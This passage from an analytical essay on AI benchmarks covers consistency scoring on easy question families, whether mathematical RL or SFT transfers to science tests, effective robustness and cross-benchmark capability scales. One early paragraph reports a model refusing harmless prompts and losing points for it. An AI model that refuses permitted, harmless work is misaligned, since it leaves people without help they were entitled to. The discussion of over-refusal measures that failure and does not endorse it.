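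The gains were 28 points on the easy tasks, 38 on the medium ones and 12 on the hard ones. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the small gain on the hard tasks to NP-completeness, which means that no known method stays fast as the puzzles grow. But these puzzles are small, so the limits of a 7-billion-parameter model seem a more likely explanation. One kind involves finding values for three to eight true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, and a computer can try every combination in at most 2⁸ = 256 steps.

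### Easy questions in families of four

Kelly and colleagues combined altered questions with repeated attempts in Humanity's First Exam, which they published in November 2026. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original prompt, called the seed, and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or rearrange a picture. The variants may have different right answers but should require the same reasoning. One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

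Every model attempted every prompt six times, without tools. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of questions answered correctly on a single try. The strict score is the chance of getting a whole family right four times over, or 16 correct answers in all. If a model answers a prompt correctly c times out of six, the chance that four attempts picked at random from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

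where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from c. This gives 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the family's strict score. The lenient score is the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is correct.

| Model | Single try | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
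| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

Under the strict rule, the five best models averaged 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right. Refusals account for 4.4 points of Opus's shortfall, since one refusal on a harmless prompt can make the model fail a whole family.

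Kelly and colleagues seem to go too far when they infer from the lenient scores that leading models rarely lack the ability to solve these tasks. A model gets full marks on the lenient score even if it can solve only one of the four versions. By their own estimate, about half of the strict score's shortfall comes from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half from inconsistent answers to the same prompt.

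Failing one prompt only weakly predicted that a model would fail the others in its family, but different models often failed the same prompt. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong, although they seldom failed the other three. Seeds and variants were about equally hard on average, but an individual change that looks trivial to a person can evidently make a prompt much harder for models.

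Errors in visual perception caused about 73% of wrong answers, mostly through misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. More reasoning helped little with these. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. Images appear in 58% of the prompts, so many errors would involve them anyway. The 73% figure also relies on a language model's classification of the errors, though a second model put the share at 72%. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or overlooked a changed detail, for instance by giving the textbook answer to an altered riddle. Current models therefore still occasionally make the kind of mistake that perturbation studies are designed to detect.

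These failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. They applied a similar rule to the variants. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, so those models' failures played no direct part in the selection.

The strict rule is also demanding by human standards. People using only pen and paper answered 90.8% of the seeds correctly, even after the team dropped every seed that fewer than three of four people solved. The team did not ask them to answer 16 times, so no human score is comparable to the models' strict scores.

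### Why an average hides unreliability

Suppose a model scores 50% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). It might answer half of the questions correctly every time and the other half never, or it might have an even chance on each question. The first model would answer 50% of the questions correctly four times in a row, and the second only 0.5⁴, or about 6%. In general, if m is the average score on a single try and attempts are independent, then

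m⁴ ≤ share of questions answered correctly four times out of four ≤ m.

The average alone doesn't show where a model falls within this range. Averaging over more attempts makes the estimate of m more precise but doesn't narrow the range, so averaging five attempts per question, as Zhai and colleagues did on HLE, would not distinguish the two models either. To distinguish them, evaluators have to report how often a model's answers to each question match the key across attempts.

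Even with that information, a hard set contains few of the questions on which mistakes would be most surprising. When a model misses a graduate-level chemistry question, the natural explanation is that the question was too hard. That explanation is less plausible when a model miscounts coffee mugs, but HLE's reviewers marked down such easy questions.

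## Does training on one subject and testing on a hard set show transfer?

Researchers who develop training methods more often change the model than the benchmark's questions. They train it further on one subject, usually mathematics, and test it before and after on GPQA Diamond or a similar set from other subjects. If the score rises, they often report out-of-distribution generalisation. The comparison can show that the training raised the score, but not that mathematical ability carried over to science.

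In these papers, "out-of-distribution" usually means different from the extra training data, regardless of what the model saw in pretraining. *EchoRL* (2026) applies the label to GPQA Diamond and ARC-c, a set of grade-school science questions that must be among the most familiar material on the web. GPQA can also be close to the extra training data. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards for meeting criteria drawn from scientific documents. Its largest gains on outside tests were on GPQA, which the paper calls the most natural target for transfer.

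### Two ways to train a model further

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect worked solutions, often from a stronger model, and train their own model to reproduce them piece by piece. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts and a program checks the final answers. GRPO, a common version of RL, compares several attempts at the same problem. If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, attempt i gets the weight

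Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r.

Training then makes attempts with positive weights more likely and attempts with negative weights less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the problem. RL therefore mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can sometimes solve. In *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025), SFT helped more than RL on problems the model had always failed, but it made the model worse at some easier ones.

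### What the papers report

In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 mathematics problems with LUFFY, a method that mixes a stronger model's solutions into RL. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 11.1% to 39.9%. The paper reports an advantage of more than 6.2 points on out-of-distribution tasks, but this compares LUFFY with a model another team trained on other data. Ordinary RL on Yan and colleagues' data scored 40.4% on GPQA and came within half a point of LUFFY on the average of three out-of-distribution tests. A version of LUFFY with more training reached 49.0% on GPQA, so the method may have an advantage that appears only with longer training.

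The gains in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) are smaller. After training on mathematics, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 25.8% on GPQA with the paper's method and 23.2% with the strongest rival method. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 39.9% and 35.9%, respectively. The paper concludes that its method improves general reasoning ability, but both of the smaller model's scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options.

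### Does mathematical training improve general ability?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that many had gains in mathematics that did not transfer to other tasks. RL-trained models usually did better than SFT-trained ones. Because the models also differed in many other ways, Huan and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained the SFT copy on a larger model's correct solutions and the RL copy with rewards for correct answers.

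| Test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

On GPQA alone, the two methods look almost equally good, with a gap of 1.8 points, or fewer than four of the 198 questions. On IFEval the gap is nearly 28 points, because SFT badly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. A hard science test may be a poor way to detect this kind of damage, since it rewards the same long, careful working as mathematics does.

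To summarise transfer in one number, Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

Transferability Index = 100 × (mean relative gain elsewhere) / (mean relative gain in mathematics).

A relative gain is the change in score divided by the untrained model's score, so a test with a very low starting score can outweigh the rest. On ACPBench, a planning test, the untrained model scored 10.7% and both trained copies scored over 65%, a relative gain of more than 500%. For other reasoning tasks, the paper gives an index of 68.6 for SFT and 79.6 for RL. Applying the formula to its published scores gives about 86 and 84, which would put SFT ahead of RL. The individual scores are a better guide than the index.

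The SFT copy's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, was also 50 times the RL copy's. Two later papers argue that such choices explain much of SFT's poor results. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, also got weak transfer when they trained Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass over 20,480 mathematics solutions. After eight passes, its GPQA score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% and its IFEval score from 64.2% to 68.9%. Several scores dipped early in training and then recovered, and Huan and colleagues had stopped after one and a half passes. But the longer training also made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests.

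Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that RL usually gets more data, because the model makes several attempts at every problem. When they gave SFT as many solutions as RL had used, about 138,000, it did as well as RL on a set of twelve tests outside mathematics. A mixture of solutions from two models did better still, but 90% of that mixture came from a model already trained with RL, so SFT was largely copying what RL had found.

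RL does not always transfer either. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used RL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points on mathematics tests and fell by 1.8 points on the others. Programming improved, but accuracy fell on the tests of law, medicine, finance and fact-checking taken together. The same training on a small Llama model raised accuracy outside mathematics by 1.4 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's result may differ from Huan and colleagues' because the model had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1, so it had less to gain from learning to do so.

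### Other explanations for a higher score

**Answer format.** Before training, Yan and colleagues' model scored 11.1% on GPQA, less than half the 25% expected from random guessing. It must often have failed to give an answer that the marking program could read. Learning to give readable answers could account for about 14 of the 29 points it gained, and for more if it already knew some of the science.

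Differences in testing can affect scores just as much. Qwen2.5-7B, with no further training, scored 32.8% on MMLU-Pro in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* and 9.2% in Hou and colleagues' tests. After one kind of SFT on mathematics, it scored 1.1% in Hou and colleagues' tests, well below the roughly 10% expected from guessing. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have erased that much of the model's general knowledge.

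The control is another copy of the model, trained only on format by rewarding any readable answer, right or wrong. Its score serves as the "before" score. Researchers should also report how many answers the marking program could not read.

**Longer reasoning.** A model may do better in science because it has learned to work through problems at length, whatever the subject. Ren and colleagues tested this by varying what Qwen3-14B-Base learned from:

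| Training data | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| None | 44.1% |
| Mathematics, short solutions only | 48.3% |
| Countdown, an arithmetic game, with long reasoning | 53.0% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 63.3% |

Training on the game produced almost half the gain of the full mathematics data, and about twice the gain of the short mathematics solutions. Ren and colleagues suggest that habits such as checking and backtracking carry over between subjects. Length alone is not enough, since the longest responses during training tended to coincide with the lowest scores. Training on a game with long reasoning is therefore a useful control if every copy of the model has the same response length limit. If the copy trained on mathematics still does better, something more specific than a habit of long reasoning has carried over.

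Mathematics problems contain no organic chemistry, so a model that does better on chemistry questions after mathematical training must be making better use of what it learned in pretraining. This is a real improvement, but it does not show that the model can handle unfamiliar science. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask the model, before the mathematical training, for the individual facts each question requires, then check whether the gain extends to questions whose facts it did not know. They could also supply the facts with every question.

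According to *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, Yue and colleagues make a related argument that RL adds no new reasoning ability. Given enough attempts at each problem, models without RL training solved more problems than RL-trained ones. This check doesn't work well on GPQA's usual four-option format, because random guessing finds the right answer within ten attempts 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

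If GPQA questions contaminated the pretraining data, they would raise scores both before and after the training, but the training may also make memorised answers easier to retrieve, which would raise the second score further. Yan and colleagues shuffled the answer options, which stops a model from relying on a memorised letter, but not on the memorised text of an answer. Questions written after the model's release would be a stronger control.

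**Noise.** In *SHAPE* (2026), a new training method scored 54.4% on GPQA Diamond with Qwen3-4B, against 52.8% for ordinary GRPO, a difference of about three questions. Asking each question several times makes such a comparison steadier, but doesn't show how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the training. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports three training runs per method on school mathematics. Scores on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation between runs of 5.7 points with one method and 0.7 with another. A four-point gain from a single run could therefore be luck or a solid result, depending on the method, and researchers can only find out which by repeating the training.

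### The Oracle Performance Gap

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* makes a broader criticism, that existing benchmarks can barely tell whether RL has generalised. For each benchmark, the researchers trained one copy of a model on the training questions and another, which they call the oracle, on the test questions themselves. They then gave both copies the test and calculated

Oracle Performance Gap = (oracle's score − other copy's score) / oracle's score.

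With RL, the oracle had almost no advantage. It should have had a clear one if the test questions required something that the training questions could not teach. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Benchmark and method | Untrained | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, RL | 68.80% | 74.04% | 74.00% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K, RL | 88.40% | 91.72% | 91.87% | 0.16% |
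| MATH, SFT | 68.80% | 42.00% | 64.20% | 34.58% |

The researchers conclude that testing on unseen questions is no longer a good way to measure generalisation under RL. They also found a near-zero gap with a second RL algorithm, with Llama-3-8B, and on tests of medicine and logic. But the gap does not necessarily support their conclusion.

Imagine a model that scores 20% before training and 90% after training on either set of questions. Its gap is zero, and it has generalised superbly. A model that goes from 89% to 90% on either set also has a gap of zero, but it has learned next to nothing. The formula can't distinguish these cases because it leaves out the untrained model's score. A more informative figure would be the share of the oracle's improvement that the ordinary training achieved:

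(trained score − untrained score) / (oracle's score − untrained score).

The ratio is 5.24/5.20, or about 100%, for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH. It is only 81% for the 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, although the Oracle Performance Gap there is just 1.07%.

On MATH, the model seems to have generalised well but learned only a modest amount. Training on the training questions helped as much as training on the test questions. A tenth of the training questions was enough to reach 73.64% and produce more than nine tenths of the total gain. That would make sense if RL mainly improved general habits that a model can practise on almost any problem, such as finishing a solution and stating the answer clearly.

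The oracle is also a poor upper limit for what memorisation could achieve. RL rewards a model for correct answers but never shows it the solution, so the model can't learn from a problem it always fails. After five passes of training on the test questions, the oracle still got 26% of them wrong. When Srivastava and colleagues trained a similar model on MATH's test questions, it scored 97.8%.

The SFT results are even harder to interpret. Training on the questions and official answers alone cut the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 68.80% to 23.60%. Training with a stronger model's worked solutions instead gave 42.00%, the score used to calculate the 34.58% gap. Even the SFT oracle scored below the untrained model. The gap is therefore between two models that training had made worse, yet the paper treats it as the normal difference between seen and unseen questions. Perhaps the short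 official answers taught the models to skip their working. Whatever the cause, a training method that lowers scores this much is a poor standard for judging RL.

The size of the gain on HeadQA, reported as a rise from 52.24% to 75.20%, is uncertain. The untrained score is identical to the SFT oracle's, to two decimal places, for both sizes of model, which looks like a copying error. Without that problem, HeadQA would be better evidence that RL generalises.

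### Gains that shrink with distance

The same paper's distance test addresses generalisation more directly. This is the test in which models trained on 2,000 similar problems, out of 44,785, and then attempted others at increasing distances. To measure distance, the researchers used a program that turns each problem into a vector, a list of numbers, so that problems with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For two vectors u and v, the distance is

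1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is zero when they point the same way. The researchers divided the remaining problems into five groups by distance from the centre of the training set and tested the models on 80 problems from each. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the untrained model.

| Model | Nearest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
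| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The losses at the far end amount to two or three problems out of 80, so they are weak evidence that training did any harm. The steady decline is stronger evidence that distance matters, because if it made no difference, five results would fall in exactly this order only once in 120 times. The second model isn't fully independent confirmation, because both models took the same test.

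A word problem about cutting ropes may be far in meaning from a bare question about greatest common factors, although both need the same calculation. Distance in meaning also can't fully explain transfer. GPQA's biology and chemistry questions should be further from mathematics than other mathematics problems are, yet both model copies that Huan and colleagues trained improved on GPQA by more than 13 points. They used 47,000 varied problems rather than 2,000 similar ones, and their starting model had more to gain because it had no instruction training.

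### Training on hard and easy problems

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* also reports that models trained on hard problems do well on easy ones, while models trained on easy problems struggle with hard ones. The researchers had a language model sort MATH problems into five difficulty levels, then trained a separate copy of the model being tested on each level. These results are for the 7-billion-parameter model and include the untrained model's scores, which the paper omits when discussing the asymmetry.

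| Trained on | Score on easiest level | Score on hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 95.5% | 52.0% |
| Easiest level | 97.0% | 52.0% |
| Hardest level | 94.5% | 64.0% |

The paper contrasts two scores: 94.5% on easy problems for the copy trained on hard ones, and 52.0% on hard problems for the copy trained on easy ones. But the untrained model scored slightly above 94.5% on the easy problems and exactly 52.0% on the hard ones. Neither kind of training transferred to the other level, and the contrast reflects only the difficulty of the problems. The only large gain, from 52.0% to 64.0%, was on the same hard problems that the copy had trained on.

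Results on new problems give the claim some support. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 69.0% before training, 72.0% after training on the easiest level and 78.5% after training on the hardest, so hard problems were evidently better training material for it. But training on the easiest level also raised its accuracy on the hardest from 22.5% to 32.5%, which contradicts the idea that skills carry over only from hard to easy. The larger model averaged 79.0%, 79.0% and 81.5% in the same three conditions. The researchers also used scores on this same test to choose which version of each copy to report, so all the gains may be somewhat too high.

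### Designing a sound test of transfer

Suppose a team wants to show that RL on competition mathematics improves a model's answers to graduate science questions. It should publish the training problems and remove any that involve physics, chemistry or biology. If the team starts from a model with public pretraining data, such as Olmo 3, it can search that data for science questions close to those in the test.

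The team should also measure how far each test question is from the mathematics problems, both in meaning and in the methods it requires, and report the gain at each distance. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) does part of this by arranging eight mathematics tests roughly by their distance from the training set, GSM8K.

Comparing four versions of the model that differ only in their training would control for the effects of format and long reasoning. All four should have the same prompt, response limit and marking program, and the three trained versions should have equal amounts of training. The scores below are invented.

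| Version | Training | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 30% |
| Format | Reward for any readable answer | 39% |
| Game | RL on an arithmetic game with long reasoning | 45% |
| Mathematics | RL on competition mathematics | 49% |

Someone who compared only the scores before and after training would attribute all 19 points to mathematics. If the effects are additive, 9 of these points come from format, 6 from habits that the game also teaches, and 4 from mathematics itself.

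The 4-point difference could still be due to chance. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between one run of the game version and one of the mathematics version has a standard error of about 2.8 points. With five runs of each, the standard error of the difference between their averages falls to √(2²/5 + 2²/5) ≈ 1.3 points, and a 4-point difference becomes hard to attribute to chance.

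The team should name several tests before training begins, including GPQA. Newly written science questions without answer options would reduce the roles of memory and guessing. Tests of programming and law would help show how far the gain extends, and a test of following instructions could reveal damage of the kind that did not show up on GPQA in Huan and colleagues' study. If the 4-point advantage also appeared on the new science questions, the team could reasonably claim that mathematical training had improved the model's scientific reasoning. To claim that the model had generalised beyond its whole training distribution, the team would also have to find the gain on questions with no close matches in the pretraining data.

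## Do scores on hard question sets predict performance elsewhere?

Someone choosing a model for chemistry work needs to know whether models that score higher on GPQA also tend to do better chemistry work, but may not care what kind of training produced the scores. Researchers first measured this kind of prediction well in image classification, where they could test hundreds of models on two sets of photographs and plot one accuracy against the other.

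### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 models, each on images from the same source as its training data and on images from elsewhere, such as satellite photographs taken in later years. In most cases, plotting the models' two scores against each other gave points close to a straight line. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and a later reproduction of it, the line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. For the satellite photographs, the figure was 98.4%. Training a model for longer or on more of the same data moved it along the line.

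The line is straight only if the accuracies are first put on a different scale, because no model can exceed 100%. A common choice is the logit,

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)),

which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 90% to 93% then counts for about as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. The line is

logit(shifted accuracy) = w · logit(standard accuracy) + b,

where researchers estimate w and b from ordinary models.

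Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used such a line to separate robustness from general accuracy. A model's effective robustness is

ρ = accuracy on the shifted set − accuracy that the line predicts from the standard set.

Suppose a model scores 75% on the standard photographs, and the line predicts 60% on the shifted ones. If the model scores 66% on the shifted photographs, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points. A second model scores 85% on the standard set and 72% on the shifted set, as the line predicts. Its effective robustness is zero, although it classifies the shifted photographs better than the first model.

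Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, 86 of which used techniques meant to make them robust. Few of these techniques gave any effective robustness on unmodified photographs from new sources. Training on far more data sometimes helped, but at best it reduced the loss of accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test from 8.6 to 7.5 points. For most models, then, little besides the standard score helped researchers predict the score on the shifted test.

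### Where the line breaks

Accuracy on familiar data does not always predict accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue samples from some hospitals and tested them on samples from another. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% on the new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs also weakened the relation between accuracy on the original photographs and accuracy on the altered ones. A linear fit explained only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs.

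Miller and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model to explain the linear relation. In it, the relation is linear when the change in the data does not depend on the particular models under test, but it can bend sharply when someone chooses the change with those models in mind, as in model-based filtering. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

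When SWAG, a filtered language test of common sense, came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. A steep early rise on a filtered set can therefore exaggerate progress elsewhere. This effect was probably smaller on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), because its early scores suggest that filtering only slightly disadvantaged the models used as filters.

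### Language models have no agreed standard score

Measuring effective robustness requires a standard score, which is a model's accuracy on new examples from its training distribution. This was simple when everyone trained on ImageNet. Pretraining complicated it even for images. In a test with wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained on wildlife alone. Developers of language models train on different collections of text, most of them undisclosed, so no single test set can serve as the standard for all language models.

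Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of standard test set can change which models look more robust. They compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used the rebuilt ImageNet test as the shifted set. The YFCC models looked more robust when the standard test set came from ImageNet, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when it came from YFCC. Each group scored low on the standard test drawn from data it had not trained on, so its predicted score on the shifted set was also low, and its actual score looked better by comparison.

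To correct this, they predicted the score under distribution shift from both standard scores at once, and most of the apparent differences shrank. In another comparison, the average effective robustness of ImageNet models on a reproduction of CIFAR-10 fell from 3.9 points to 0.6.

Shi and colleagues studied only images, but the same thing could happen with language models. If researchers used MATH as the standard test and GPQA as the shifted one, a model trained mainly on biology papers would look remarkably robust because it did badly on MATH. The remedy would require a test set that matched each developer's training data, which outsiders cannot build.

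Researchers who do control the training can check whether success on one shifted set predicts success on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At several points during training, they tested each model on the kind of sentences it was learning from and on seven other sets. For each of the seven they calculated

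residual = actual score − score predicted from in-domain accuracy,

and then measured how the residuals on different sets moved together. Some pairs of sets had a positive correlation and others a negative one, and the sign for the same pair could change from one model to another. One 30-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on one shifted set and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%.

This experiment directly tests the assumption that success on one unfamiliar set is good evidence of success on others, and the results count against it. But the models are old and the experiment covers only one task. It also follows each model through one training run, where differences in ability are much smaller than those between models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. Large differences between models on one set may predict differences on others, even if small ones don't.

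### One scale for many benchmarks

Without a standard score, researchers can still ask whether models that do well on some benchmarks do well on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave every model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = σ(α · (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

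This is a logistic curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases, and is low when a benchmark mixes very easy tasks with very hard ones. Ho and colleagues chose the values that best reproduced the actual scores. Because only differences between capability and difficulty matter, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

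GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 on this scale, and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has a capability of 2.65. The table gives the scores the curve predicts for them on WinoGrande and on a hypothetical harder benchmark.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0 | 1 | 85% | 93% | 8 points |
| Invented | 2.2 | 5 | 10% | 90% | 80 points |

The same difference in capability produces a score gap ten times as large on the second benchmark as on the first, so point differences cannot be compared directly across benchmarks.

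Ho and colleagues found that a single capability estimate per model predicted benchmark scores fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average across benchmarks with more than 40 scores. They also compared these estimates with time horizons, a separate measure of the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but with data from only about ten models.

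The GPQA figure is good evidence that scores on a hard question set can predict performance on very different work, since answering multiple-choice science questions has little in common with carrying out a long task. The models it covers also differ widely in age and overall strength.

The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, and a good fit supports that assumption without proving it. Its prediction errors show some specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the two developers had different priorities. They also warn that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so "capability" here partly means ability in those areas.

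### Why benchmark scores rise together

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines a public leaderboard from July 2026 that includes academic tests and four tests of practical or paid work, such as GDPval. For 96 model configurations with complete results, Zhu hid each of the four work tests in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a version with three separate factors explained 81%.

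The average still included the other three work tests, so the forecast of work performance did not rely on exams alone. Zhu did not run the stricter check of hiding all four work tests at once. A model's release date and scale, without any benchmark scores, already explained 46%.

Release dates matter because models get better at many things in the same year. Suppose that every year developers buy better chemistry questions and examples of office work for training. Scores on chemistry exams and office tasks will rise together, even if training on one does nothing for the other. A model's chemistry score would then help predict its office score, but raising the chemistry score wouldn't necessarily raise the office score.

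If a developer trains a model intensively on GPQA-style questions and this raises its GPQA score by 20 points without improving anything else, predictions based on earlier models will overestimate its performance on other tasks. A GPQA score far above what the model's other results would predict is a warning sign of such training, although a real strength in science would produce the same pattern.

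Zhu recommends comparing models released at about the same time, which removes much of the trend over time that benchmarks share. When Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the largest common factor's share of the shared variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no fall.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) notes that models learn from overlapping collections of text, which could make their scores rise together without any common reasoning mechanism. Krakauer measured how much of the variation in scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval a single component could explain. This share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The fall may be a sign of growing specialisation, but the later group contains only four models. The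 scores of four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so a single component could explain at least a third of the variation whatever the scores were.

### Open problems in mathematics

Scores on different benchmarks can agree because the benchmarks share weaknesses, such as answers that have leaked into training data. Open mathematical problems have no known answers to leak or for a model to memorise. These problems are also what mathematicians work on, so they provide an outside check on mathematical question sets.

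In mid-2025, the headline news was that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By late 2026, models were doing very well on open mathematical problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of these problems within a few months. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models.

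Many of these results came soon after models had saturated FrontierMath's top tier in September, as one would expect if FrontierMath scores measured real mathematical ability. FrontierMath marks only a final number or expression, so a model could have scored well while being poor at justifying its answers. The results also address this concern, because solving an open problem usually requires a proof.

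OpenAI's results of October 2026 cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems its model attempted, or about 9%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was doing much more than searching for exceptions to conjectures. OpenAI supplied a complete proof for 42% of the results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

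About 6% of the attempted problems were therefore solved in full. This is consistent with a score near 100% on FrontierMath's top tier, because mathematicians had solved every FrontierMath problem in advance but had failed to solve these. It also means that the FrontierMath score gave no estimate of the success rate on open problems.

The two figures also came from different models. The 372 results came from an unreleased internal model, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), and the Claude models behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis were internal too. A public model's FrontierMath score is therefore only indirect evidence of what these internal models can do, and the same is true of their proofs as evidence about the public model.

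The First Proof project avoided this difficulty in its second round by admitting only systems built on public models. In the pilot round, in February 2026, companies' internal systems had done far better than their public ones. Mathematicians supplied ten research problems for the second round, and paid experts spent two days marking the proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system solved six or seven problems and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five.

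The best system used the same ChatGPT model but could consult other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. Its lead of about two problems therefore came from the software around the model. HLE and GPQA scores are usually for a model working alone, so they would not have shown this difference. Howlett also reports that the systems produced large amounts of worthless material, which people had to sort from the good proofs. Question sets with short answers and an official key avoid this work, but a mathematician who uses the model still has to do it.

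Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* argues for a fixed list of open problems because, although impressive results show what AI can do, it is hard to tell how common they are without choosing the problems beforehand. The list has had 50 problems since July 2026. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the AI clearly contributed the core ideas. It withheld credit for a solution whose human authors could not separate their reasoning from the model's.

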